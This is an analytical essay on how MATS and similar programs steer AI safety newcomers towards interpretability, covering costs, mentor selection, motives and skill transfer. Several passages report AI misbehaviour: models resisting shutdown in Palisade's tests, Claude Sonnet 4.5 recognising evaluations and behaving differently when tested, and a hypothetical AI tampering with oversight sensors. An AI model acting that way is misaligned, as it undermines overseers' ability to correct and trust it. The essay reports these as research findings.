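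Interpretability is cheap for trainees partly because large companies have paid for expensive tools and given them away. Projects are much easier when these tools already exist for the model being studied. A fellow can use a large set of ready-made autoencoders to study a Gemma model, but may have to train new ones for a model that has none.

### Entry costs in other kinds of safety research

Evaluations can be even easier to start. A beginner can write a set of questions, send them to a model through a paid API and score the answers, without running the model or knowing how a transformer works. If a test has 1,000 questions, each question and its answer together take 1,000 tokens, and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the test costs $10. If the model also writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, the cost rises to about $200. Tests of agents that work on software for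 hours cost much more and need secure environments, but a first project can avoid them.

A result from an evaluation can be as hard to interpret as a patching score. Palisade Research, which tests dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that models resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind read their chains of thought and found that the models seemed to be trying to finish their task. They stopped resisting when he told them that allowing a shutdown was more important than finishing. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could do this sort of work on openly available reasoning models. Rajamanoharan used the methods of an evaluation, but MATS counts research on chains of thought as interpretability, so some of the cheapest interpretability projects don't involve a model's internals.

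Oversight and control projects vary more in cost. In a simple experiment, a student might use paid APIs to have one model do a task while another monitors it for sabotage. Other projects need a model deliberately trained to misbehave, which the student must find or train. In 2025, Nanda thought AI control and the study of such models had weaker teaching resources than interpretability.

Theoretical alignment research, the subject of the original MATS trial, needs no computing power or access to a model. But beginners often can't run an experiment to find out where an argument goes wrong, so they depend heavily on expert readers for feedback.

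| Type of first project | Computing | Access | Main difficulty for a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a small model | Laptop or free notebook | Downloadable weights | Interpreting the result |
| Using released sparse autoencoders | One or a few rented chips | Weights and matching autoencoders | Learning the tools, judging the features |
| Training a full set of autoencoders | A large company's resources | Weights and stored activations | Cost and engineering |
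| Simple evaluation | A few dollars to a few hundred | Paid interface or open model | Designing a valid test |
| Oversight and control experiment | Interface fees, sometimes training | Depends on the project | Building a realistic setting |
| Theory | Almost none | None | Getting expert feedback |

Computing costs help explain why newcomers chose interpretability over research that involves training large language models, but not why they chose it over evaluations or theory. Its clearer advantage was the combination of a shared library, worked exercises and a long list of suggested projects. A few people, especially Nanda and ARENA's founder Callum McDougall, produced much of this material. Interpretability suited this kind of teaching, but ARENA's new chapter shows that other agendas could have had similar materials earlier if someone had written them.

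### What AI coding agents changed in 2025 and 2026

AI models have made research code faster to write and understand. In July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin that his latest group of about eight MATS fellows was noticeably more productive than earlier ones. He guessed that language models were the main reason but acknowledged that the fellows might just have been unusually good. This was one mentor's impression of a small group, with no measured comparison.

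Nanda gave two reasons why the effect might be large in interpretability. Language models were more useful to newcomers than to experts, since they could explain unfamiliar ideas on demand. They were also better at writing short prototypes than at changing large programs that many engineers had built over years. Most beginners' interpretability projects consist of short, separate experiments, which suited the coding assistants of the time.

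He still wanted students to do the learning themselves. In September 2025 he recommended Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, for research, but told people working through ARENA to use a chatbot only as a tutor and not to copy its code. He thought Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was useful for first drafts and throwaway work but bad for learning. He advised researchers to rewrite an important experiment by hand before publishing if an agent had written most of it, in case they had missed a mistake.

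By 2026, researchers were also building agents to do interpretability, and familiar exercises had become a poor way to test them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 response that describes the Mary and John circuit and the roles of its main heads, referring to published work and TransformerLens tutorials. The response wrongly credits the original work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent that gives the right explanation may have remembered it rather than discovered it. For the same reason, replicating a famous result is now weaker evidence that an applicant can do research.

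Coding agents also write evaluation code and explain papers on other subjects, so they have probably reduced the advantage that interpretability gained from its tutorials and tools. Nanda suggested that if AI makes research and programming labour cheap, computing power will be the main constraint, and projects that use little of it will be able to expand faster. That would favour interpretability over research that requires training large models, but small evaluations would benefit just as much.

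## How the supply of mentors sets the mix of research

Interpretability made up 44% of MATS fellows' research in the winter of 2023–24. Low costs explain only part of this share, and the supply of mentors explains more of it. MATS chooses its mentors first, divides the places among them, and then has each mentor pick fellows, so a newcomer can only work on a subject that some mentor offers.

### How MATS chooses mentors

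For the winter of 2023–24, researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, and MATS's executive team judged them by six criteria:

1. How much would further work on their research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What do experts whom MATS trusts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much could the field learn from exploring the agenda, and might it lead to a new paradigm?
4. How much experience does the person have of research and mentoring?
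5. How would the person spend their time without MATS's support?
6. How would supporting the person and their fellows shape ideas and talent across AI safety?

MATS might therefore pass over a good researcher who could already recruit students through a university, because its support would add little. Its cohort was about an eighth the size of the whole technical field, so it also worried that it could steer the field by accident if it took too many mentors with the same style of research. It wanted to support varied research approaches in case some failed.

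Those criteria still produced a cohort in which interpretability was by far the largest subject, and MATS afterwards decided to take fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability's share may have been so large partly because MATS planned one cohort at a time. It preferred improving the next program to putting much effort into later ones, so it had little reason to spend years finding mentors in subjects that had few.

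MATS started with mentors mainly because it considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Another reason was that funders' enthusiasm for a round's mentors helped to set its budget. At least one person has had roles in both mentoring and funding. Jake Mendel, who has a mentor profile on MATS's website, is a program officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder.

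MATS invited about 30 people from safety charities, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers to advise on mentor selection for the winter of 2024–25, and 12 were available, according to Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd's *MATS mentor selection*. The advisors rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and suggested how many fellows each should have. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some applicants rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisors had biases.

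Half of the advisors, including Nanda, worked on some kind of interpretability, usually alongside other subjects, but interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate of any group. MATS asked advisors to declare conflicts of interest and did not count their ratings of themselves.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
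| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

(The agency track covers theories of how ideal agents behave, how they interact and how one could be aligned with another.)

If MATS had accepted interpretability researchers at the average rate of 44%, it would have had 10 or 11 of them instead of 7. Some of the shortfall may be due to the quality of the applicants rather than their subject, but outsiders can't tell how much because MATS did not publish individual ratings. One reader complained that the summary statistics were too vague for anyone to check the process. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors.

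MATS had a surplus of mentors by this time. The 87 mentor applicants wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS planned to admit 80 fellows. For summer 2025, 115 mentors applied, about twice as many as MATS took. MATS could therefore choose how much interpretability research to support, but it had less choice in subjects where few mentors applied, such as governance.

### How mentors get their places and pick their fellows

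In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had too little money for all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow would be most valuable, up to the maximum that mentor had set. MATS might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a less experienced one a first, but it might also choose to give a new mentor one fellow rather than give a veteran an eighth. This rule helps research areas with experienced mentors willing to run large streams.

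Mentors then set their own entrance questions. David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Jessica Rumbelow asked what they could find out about a model's training data from its outputs alone. These questions have little in common with Nanda's ten-hour interpretability problem, so preparing for one stream would have helped little with another.

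Mentors also made their decisions separately. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with 12 of the 40 mentors for summer 2024 and offers from five, which was unusual. An applicant with several offers could choose between subjects, but someone with a single offer had to accept that mentor's subject or turn MATS down.

MATS has since centralised the first stages of selection, beginning with the summer 2026 cohort, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data. About 2,200 people applied, streams reviewed about 600 of them, and MATS made about 120 offers. The analysis also found that interpretability streams weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. If that pattern holds in other years, the choice of mentors affects what kind of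 people enter the field as well as what they study.

For the program that begins in January 2027, MATS tested applicants to its experimental research track before letting them apply to particular streams. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and a matching process combined their rankings with the applicants' own. Applicants' preferences now formally affect the match, but only among the streams on offer.

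Some fellows choose their subject after they arrive. In the largest group stream of summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects at the start. MATS gave fellows about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. The pitches ranged from AI control to model internals and the welfare of AI systems, so fellows in this stream had a much wider choice of subject than those who joined a single interpretability mentor.

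### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda's ten fellows in the winter of 2023–24 made up 16% of the cohort, but more than a third of the roughly 28 people working on interpretability. If MATS had spread his ten places across other subjects, interpretability's share of the cohort would have dropped to about 28%. Interpretability would probably still have been the largest subject, but with a much smaller lead.

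In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview for The Inside View, he discussed mentoring nine people at once in an earlier round. He can supervise so many because his fellows work in pairs and have already shown that they can work independently. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he planned to take about eight fellows and meet each pair for an hour and a half a week. His meetings would therefore take about six hours a week in total, not counting messages and comments on drafts.

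As MATS grew, his stream became a smaller part of it. He had eight fellows in summer 2025, which was 8% of that cohort and half his share of the winter 2023–24 cohort. The total number of fellows he had worked with still grew with each round, and had reached about 60 by summer 2026, according to MATS.

Nanda also reaches more people through the training phase before the main program. In the winter of 2023–24, 24 of his trainees received stipends of $4,800 each, about $115,000 in all, and another 15 took part without a stipend because money was short. He now calls this the exploration phase, and it still ends with a research sprint in pairs. In 2025 he offered about 32 places and planned to take about one in four participants into the main program. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) lists the same number of places for the following year.

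People who miss the cut can still gain from the phase. In summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. If that round also had 32 trainees, about 24 missed the cut, so roughly a fifth of them found another mentor and at least a third had help with a paper, though some people may be in both groups. Nanda reports that the median participant thought the phase was 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. He was recruiting when he wrote this, but he also warned that the competition makes some people very stressed.

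Not everyone Nanda trained added to the supply of interpretability researchers. Jay Bailey went through the training in the winter of 2022–23 and did not get into the main program. Bailey described the course as a good way to find out whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability in the long term, and later worked on evaluations of advanced language models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

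Others stayed in interpretability. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works at Anthropic, runs a stream that tests how useful interpretability methods are for safety. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he offers to interview sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take. Interpretability mentors can thus, with little effort, choose from applicants who have just completed five weeks of training and a project.

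### What mentoring costs the mentors

Most mentors give up research time to supervise fellows. In a MATS survey of its mentors in the winter of 2023–24, 74% of respondents said mentoring had taken time from projects they were pursuing outside MATS. 95% said that supervising another fellow would have slowed their own work, and 20% said it would have left them less time for their existing fellows.

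Many mentors hoped that fellows would make up for this by advancing the mentor's own research agenda. Far fewer reported this benefit at the end than had expected it, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. More mentors reported helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience than had expected to. Companies that let their staff mentor may also gain recruits.

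MATS can't fix a shortage of mentors by accepting anyone willing to mentor. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. A subject with few senior researchers is therefore hard to expand quickly, even if many newcomers want to study it.

Programs also compete for the same mentors. Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, ran two training programs that winter, and some MATS mentors said they would have mentored elsewhere if they hadn't joined MATS. Recruiting such a mentor changes a program's mix of research but may not increase the total supervision available in the field.

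### The search for governance mentors

AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and agreements that could reduce risks from AI, is the clearest example of a subject in which MATS wanted mentors but struggled to find them. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS supported two governance researchers, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither took fellows beyond the training phase. MATS approached seven more people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. Another attempt the next winter had little success.

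MATS then contacted 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security about the next two programs and asked them to pass the invitation on. Seven more people expressed interest. That is 28% of the number contacted, which looks better than one in seven, but it is not a true response rate because some of the seven may have heard from someone else. MATS ended up with four governance mentors for summer 2024, or six including two who worked mainly on aligning AI with human values.

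Kidd gave two explanations for the difficulty. Other fellowships, including those of the research centre GovAI and the think tank RAND, were already making good use of the available mentors. Governance researchers might also avoid MATS because of its ties to alignment research and the Berkeley alignment community, which some people in policy prefer not to be closely associated with. He said MATS had enough money for its summer plans and would add governance mentors if it could find good ones.

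An AI policy researcher who had urged MATS to do more governance was not convinced. MATS selects both its mentors and its fellows, the researcher argued, so it can't treat the cohort's interests as a fact about the world. People interested in policy are less likely to apply to a program whose mentors mostly do technical research, and a program that wants them can change whom it invites. The researcher's example was ERA, the fellowship in Cambridge, which was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. (Technical governance is work on the technical side of rules for AI, such as ways to check that a developer is obeying them.)

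ERA's mix shows that a program could fill most of its places with governance fellows if it made governance a priority. But MATS may not have been able to do the same at the same time, because the two programs would have needed many of the same mentors. Kidd said that if ERA disappeared, MATS would try to support many of ERA's governance mentors.

His account is convincing for 2023, when MATS asked and nearly everyone declined. It is less convincing for the winter of 2024–25, when 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy and MATS turned down nine of them. The advisors may have had good reasons, but a shortage of volunteers was no longer the only limit. Governance fellows made up 10% of that cohort. If MATS had accepted all 15 mentors and given each the 2.6 fellows that the average applicant wanted, they would have had about 38 of the 77 fellows, or half, but MATS would have had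 to accept mentors whom its advisors may have rated poorly.

### Fellows who return as mentors

Interpretability's share of research could also sustain itself. If fellows trained by interpretability mentors go on to mentor in the same field, an early lead would give later cohorts more interpretability mentors.

Some former fellows have followed roughly this path. Besides Conmy, MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* lists Engels, another of Nanda's former fellows, as a mentor in interpretability and control. Joseph Bloom was in Nanda's stream in the winter of 2023–24 and, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, went on to mentor at LASR, another AI safety research program, so he added to LASR's supply of mentors rather than MATS's.

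Most of these people had already worked on interpretability when they joined MATS. Nanda names Conmy and Engels as fellows who already had several very good papers on mechanistic interpretability. Rumbelow, a fellow in autumn 2022 and a mentor a year later, had been completing a PhD in interpretability before she joined, according to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*. MATS may have helped them become mentors sooner, but it did not draw them into interpretability.

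Jesse Hoogland changed direction at MATS while in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, which was not an interpretability stream. He became interested in how models develop during training. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes how this led to developmental interpretability, a research agenda that studies how a model's internal structure forms. Hoogland returned as a mentor in the winter of 2023–24.

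Fellows in other subjects also become mentors. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* mentions Asa Cooper Stickland, from the same cohort, for work on whether language models are aware of their own situation, which is closer to evaluations. Cooper Stickland became a mentor in the winter of 2023–24, so at least three of the 16 new mentors that winter were former fellows, two of whom worked on interpretability. Two people out of 23 mentors can't account for much of that cohort's concentration in interpretability. Nanda's ten fellows account for far more of it.

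The effect could grow over time, because interpretability mentors take more fellows. If one fellow in ten later became a mentor in the same subject, then at the winter 2024–25 ratios of fellows to mentors, each interpretability mentor would produce 0.26 new mentors per cohort. That is twice as many as a governance mentor (0.13), but only slightly more than a mentor in oversight and control (0.22) or evaluations (0.21). The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real rates by subject. They can't be calculated from MATS's profiles of successful alumni, which omit most of the people who did not return.

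Former fellows can also influence which mentors MATS accepts. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow under Hubinger, was one of the advisors for the winter of 2024–25. He had published work on mechanistic interpretability before founding Apollo Research. But former fellows who want to mentor still have to be selected, and that winter MATS rejected 17 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied.

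## The complaint that newcomers choose interpretability for its intellectual appeal

Mentors decide which research places exist, but newcomers choose what to study beforehand and which mentors to apply to. Several people in the field, including some who teach interpretability, complain that newcomers take it up because it fascinates them, without asking whether it is the best way to reduce risks from AI.

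In his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda called mechanistic interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that it distracts technical people from other work. He compared neural networks to confusing alien brains that are reshaping the world, and said he felt the romantic appeal of a field that promises to explain them. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie compared the field to a honeypot. He wrote that it is very good at recruiting technical people, but that most of them would probably do better to work on something else afterwards.

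Spelled out, the complaint runs like this:

1. Newcomers choose interpretability mainly for its appeal.
2. Appeal is a poor guide to which research will reduce risk.
3. People tend to stay with the subject they choose first.
4. Interpretability therefore takes researchers who would have done more good elsewhere.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that these people would have worked on AI safety anyway.

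### Why newcomers choose interpretability

"Appeal" can mean several things. Segerie's account of his own entry has little to do with beauty. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". Nanda gave two reasons why the field suits him: he finds the problems pretty, and he gets very motivated by short feedback loops. Other critics suspect that people want skills that will get them well-paid engineering jobs. These motives would show up in different ways:

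| Motive | What the newcomer wants | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty and curiosity | To understand something strange | Interest falls when the work becomes useful but dull |
| Clear projects and quick feedback | To get results soon | Interest moves to any subject with equally good exercises |
| Fit with mathematics or machine learning | To use existing skills | People with other backgrounds choose other subjects |
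| Career advantage | Skills that employers pay for | Choices follow job openings |

Recent changes offer a partial test of this complaint. Nanda now recommends linear probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective, so people who came for elegant discoveries should be losing interest. ARENA's newer exercises on alignment science should attract people who mainly want a well-prepared first project. But nobody has published data linking applicants' choices to their reasons. A program could collect it by asking applicants for their second choice of subject and what they would do if every mentor rejected them, then checking a year later what they did. Nanda's exploration phase would suit this study because many people with similar training and ability are narrowly rejected.

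The available evidence gives some support to the idea that curiosity draws newcomers to interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons, and few people would spend a weekend on a subject just to improve their job prospects. Segerie has since said that even his rough introductions to interpretability engaged students more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions, so he schedules the subject early in his seminar.

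Segerie also ran two hackathons on spurious correlations, patterns that hold in a model's training data but fail elsewhere. Interpretability tools should help find these, and he strongly encouraged participants to use them, but nobody did. He admits this is weak evidence. It fits the idea that people like interpretability as a subject more than they need it as a tool, though participants may have lacked the time to learn the methods.

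The ARENA projects are weaker evidence of participants' motives than they seem, because Callum McDougall, who ran the round that Segerie cited, meant them as engineering practice. *ARENA 2.0*, the program's impact report, likewise calls a lack of hands-on engineering experience a massive bottleneck for people starting a career in AI safety. A participant could therefore choose an interpretability project for the practice without thinking it the best way to reduce risk. McDougall had a stake in the argument, since he joined Nanda's MATS stream after the course, but his explanation fits such short projects.

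Newcomers may also be following other people's judgment. One reader of Segerie's essay knew promising university students who had invested heavily in mechanistic interpretability because they deferred to prominent people and organisations, including Nanda and Redwood Research. The reader thought this deference was bad for original thinking, and had seen people at AI safety retreats give too much weight to the views of whichever speakers the organisers had invited.

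Nanda's own remarks suggest that interpretability appeals to newcomers partly because its researchers promote it well. When Wiblin asked why AI control was not just as exciting, Nanda said that most safety researchers are bad at marketing. He suggested that someone could present control as a set of interesting puzzles about outwitting a possibly superhuman schemer. He described working out how to market research as one of his hobbies and said several other interpretability researchers were good at it too. If he is right, interpretability's popularity could change when researchers in other areas learn to explain their work better.

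Richard Ngo, one of the governance researchers MATS had supported, gave a simpler explanation in his exchange with Segerie's critics and supporters. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative as promising. A newcomer can believe this and also find the subject beautiful, so evidence that newcomers enjoy interpretability doesn't show that they chose it for that reason.

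### How committed MATS fellows were to reducing risk

MATS has some evidence against the suspicion that its fellows mainly want money or status. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing risks from AI, and rated 85% of fellows at 6 or above. A score of 5 meant a fellow was partly motivated by the cause but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. Kidd cited the ratings after a reader asked why so many fellows hoped to work at the large AI companies, though he accepted that money and status probably motivated some fellows.

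A critic objected that many of the mentors worked at or closely with those companies. The critic argued that people who had chosen that career were poorly placed to judge whether a fellow wanted it for the right reasons.

MATS responded that 63% of the fellows rated 5 or below had a mentor at one of the large AI companies, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or above. Since 85% of all rated fellows scored 6 or above, these figures imply that about a third had a company mentor, and that about 71% of that group scored 6 or above. Leaving out the company mentors' ratings would therefore raise the overall share from 85% to about 92%.

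MATS suggested that company mentors might be stricter judges, or that their fellows might really be less committed. The critic found the second explanation much more likely. The breakdown also doesn't fully answer the objection, because mentors outside the companies may still have worked closely with those companies. All the mentors were rating people they had chosen, which gave them a reason to be generous.

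The ratings are weak evidence about whether curiosity motivates fellows, because a fellow can care deeply about reducing risk and still overestimate the value of a subject because it is beautiful. MATS also didn't publish the scores by research subject, so we can't use them to tell whether interpretability fellows were more or less committed than those working on evaluations.

### Whether appeal is a poor guide

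Nanda has concluded that his taste for complex, elegant ideas is "often quite misleading". In an early project, he studied a small network trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. He examined the weights and found that the network had learned an unexpectedly beautiful method using trigonometry. The project inspired him, and he hoped that researchers could eventually understand everything important in a model this way. He now thinks this ambition hasn't worked out well.

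Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of a later paper he supervised, on how small networks carry out a more general kind of mathematical operation. He started with a complicated hypothesis, found evidence for it and published. A second paper found that his team had been partly right but had missed several important things, and a third found the same about the first two. Nanda said he thinks he believes the third paper, but isn't entirely sure.

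These cases are good evidence that elegance can mislead researchers about how a network works or which method to use, but weaker evidence that it misleads them about which field to choose. Nanda responded by looking for simpler methods within interpretability, and he still thinks the field is valuable.

Quick feedback is easier to defend as a reason for choosing a problem. An important problem is a bad choice for someone who can't make progress on it, and frequent results help people notice their mistakes. Ngo argued that scientists looking for fundamental breakthroughs should seek deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality. He pointed out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Asking newcomers to justify their research by its eventual benefits could therefore rule out the most valuable work.

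Segerie answered that this argument could justify almost any research direction. He thought the only way to tell whether a direction is promising is to examine its particular plans and difficulties. Another reader of the essay compared interpretability to medieval attempts to build perpetual motion machines, which also gave people plenty to experiment with. The comparison assumes that interpretability's goal is impossible, which is the point in dispute, but it does show that people can find experiments absorbing without making progress. Ngo conceded that, given Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

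Interpretability researchers had a similar disagreement two years later. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that curiosity-driven work can be very effective but can also get stuck on unproductive questions. The team recommends setting a time limit on exploration and then checking the findings on a measurable task. One critic replied that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their work. But famous successes are a biased sample, since people remember far fewer of the fascinating questions that led nowhere. A time limit would also change little for a trainee, because a fellowship's main phase lasts only about three months.

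### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sees a danger in the preference for tractable problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) begins with the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers are doing the same.

One is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when people can't check its answers. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results,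 so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work will help humanity survive.

This process could make a field lopsided even if newcomers had no preference. Suppose 100 people split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 80% of those on the easy problem have enough results to continue, compared with 20% of those on the hard one. After two years, 32 people are left on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one. A large share of researchers in one subject is therefore poor evidence of why they chose it. MATS fellows had gone through less of this selection because many were just starting, but it could affect who became a mentor.

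Wentworth's other explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. He describes a third researcher, Carol, who is working on the same problem as Alice. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and so hide failures. She wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, for example by arguing that the easier version will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder one.

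He blames recruitment for much of this. Student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, mostly bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the hardest problems need roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD, and that short training can't replace years of study. If he is right, accessible exercises and a list of beginners' projects would mostly bring in people who can't help with those problems.

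Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and leaves the argument for that to other writing. His flinching explanation is hard to test because he treats almost any reason for choosing an easier problem as a rationalisation. None of his three invented researchers works on interpretability, and he accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His account explains how newcomers could drift towards interpretability if it were a distraction, but it can't show that interpretability is a distraction.

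People can also make a problem easier. Activation patching is simple for beginners partly because Nanda and others wrote the software and tutorials. Another reader of Segerie's essay agreed that researchers shouldn't pick problems just because they are easy, but wanted the field to find problems that matter and make them more exciting to work on. This seems a better answer to Wentworth than telling newcomers to ignore feedback, at least for problems that people can break into smaller experiments.

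### Whether first choices last

The choice of a first project matters much less if people can easily change fields. Nanda has said that MATS fellows often, but not always, want to continue in the field they worked on during the program. One fellow who did continue, McDougall, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and then moved to interpretability research at Google DeepMind, according to his profile.

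Cody Rushing, one of Nanda's former fellows, now works full time on AI control at Redwood Research, a move Nanda thinks is great. Jay Bailey went from Nanda's training to evaluations, and Segerie left interpretability to co-found the French Center for AI Safety. These cases show that people can switch, but not how many do, because they are individual examples and several are known because someone chose to mention them.

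Switching may get harder with time. One interpretability researcher has described working in a bubble where colleagues take up increasingly obscure questions that make sense mainly to each other. The researcher had noticed a habit of looking for interpretability-based solutions to every problem, and recommended talking to people in other fields. Nanda sees a similar risk for newcomers, who can easily learn only about interpretability, decide it is amazing and never consider anything else. He advises them to try several subjects and apply widely.

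### A newcomer who would have done evaluations and one who would have left

The complaint applies to a newcomer who would otherwise have worked on evaluations if she would have done more good there. That depends partly on the value of the two subjects and partly on her abilities. Nanda thought that people in AI safety overestimated how easily researchers can move between subjects, and that he would be much less effective in another field. Wiblin doubted that many 19- or 20-year-olds were much better suited to one kind of safety research than another. Nanda had no experimental evidence, but he thought the difference was large for the very best people. He said someone who is indifferent between subjects should probably choose a more neglected one.

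Another of Segerie's readers argued that people rarely do good research on a problem that doesn't excite them, particularly if they never seem to make progress. If someone would work less well on another problem, an hour spent on it can't simply replace an hour of interpretability research.

A second newcomer would otherwise have left AI safety altogether, so even a moderately useful interpretability project is a gain. McDougall had done some alignment research before, but it had made little impression on him, and he wrote that he chose mechanistic interpretability "instead of a finance career". Nanda believes the subject has brought in many people who would not otherwise be working on safety, possibly including himself. People's accounts of what they would have done are uncertain, especially when they are happy with their choice, but a choice between interpretability and finance is at least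 plausible for someone with a strong mathematics background.

A simple formula combines the two cases. Let *i* be the value of an average recruit's work in interpretability, *e* the value of the same person's work in evaluations, and *p* the share of recruits who would otherwise have left the field. If leaving counts as zero, the average gain per recruit is:

gain = i − (1 − p) × e

If interpretability work is worth 60% as much as evaluations work, its appeal does more good than harm when more than 40% of recruits would otherwise have left. If it is worth 90% as much, the threshold falls to 10%. Nobody has measured the relative value or the share who would have left, so the complaint may hold for only some programs.

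The formula counts every recruit as an addition to interpretability, which is wrong for a fellowship with a fixed number of places. MATS has far more applicants than places, so if a newcomer had turned down a place with an interpretability mentor, the mentor could probably have given it to another applicant, who would also have worked on interpretability. The subject's appeal can give mentors better applicants to choose from, but it can't increase the number of places unless MATS expands in response to demand.

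It can also produce more disappointment. Segerie noted that interpretability streams were among the most competitive at MATS, and that some people tried hard to get in, failed and lost motivation. If someone drawn in by the subject gives up on AI safety after a rejection, the field loses a newcomer. Newcomers' tastes have a more direct effect on hackathons, independent study and AI Safety Camp, where people can choose or propose their own projects.

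## Whether interpretability projects train general research skills

One argument for starting with interpretability is that training in it also makes people better researchers in other areas of safety, such as evaluations or control. If so, a newcomer who picks interpretability because it is fascinating and later moves to other safety research loses little.

Interpretability projects should make people better at other safety research than no training would, as almost any period of supervised research should. Program staff deciding how to divide places between subjects need to know whether a stronger claim is true, that these projects prepare people for other safety research at least as well as the same months spent on another agenda.

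Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has made the claim most openly, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that interpretability researchers have "skills, tools, and tastes that transfer well to important problems" outside the field's traditional work. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%.

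Interpretability researchers fixed an evaluation, which is good evidence that their tools are useful outside their own field. It is weaker evidence that interpretability projects teach trainees general research skills, because Lindsey's team was experienced, had access to the internals of a leading model, and solved the problem with its own expertise instead of learning another field's methods.

### The skills an interpretability project exercises

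The case for transfer is strongest for experimental design. To use activation patching well, a researcher has to isolate a single cause and choose a measure that won't mislead. The DeepMind team thinks this is similar to working out which small edit to a prompt would test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour. Senthooran Rajamanoharan used the same logic to study models that resisted shutdown, although he edited an instruction rather than activations.

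Interpretability researchers can also easily be wrong, because they usually have no known answer to check their results against. These mistakes teach them scepticism only if they discover them. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with few active features. It now thinks it learned little in its early months about whether the method would do what it had hoped. It learned more by making predictions that could fail. For example, it expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. If experienced researchers can rely on a misleading measure for months, a fellow with ten weeks probably needs a mentor who insists on testing predictions that could fail.

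Beginners practice engineering less in short interpretability experiments than in work on control or on tests of AI agents, which often needs larger software systems that keep running. In the 2024 survey behind *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a former machine learning engineer thought their engineering skills would have improved more if they had stayed in their old job, because the technical problems there were harder. Another respondent would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. The survey doesn't give either person's research subject, so the problem may affect short research fellowships in general.

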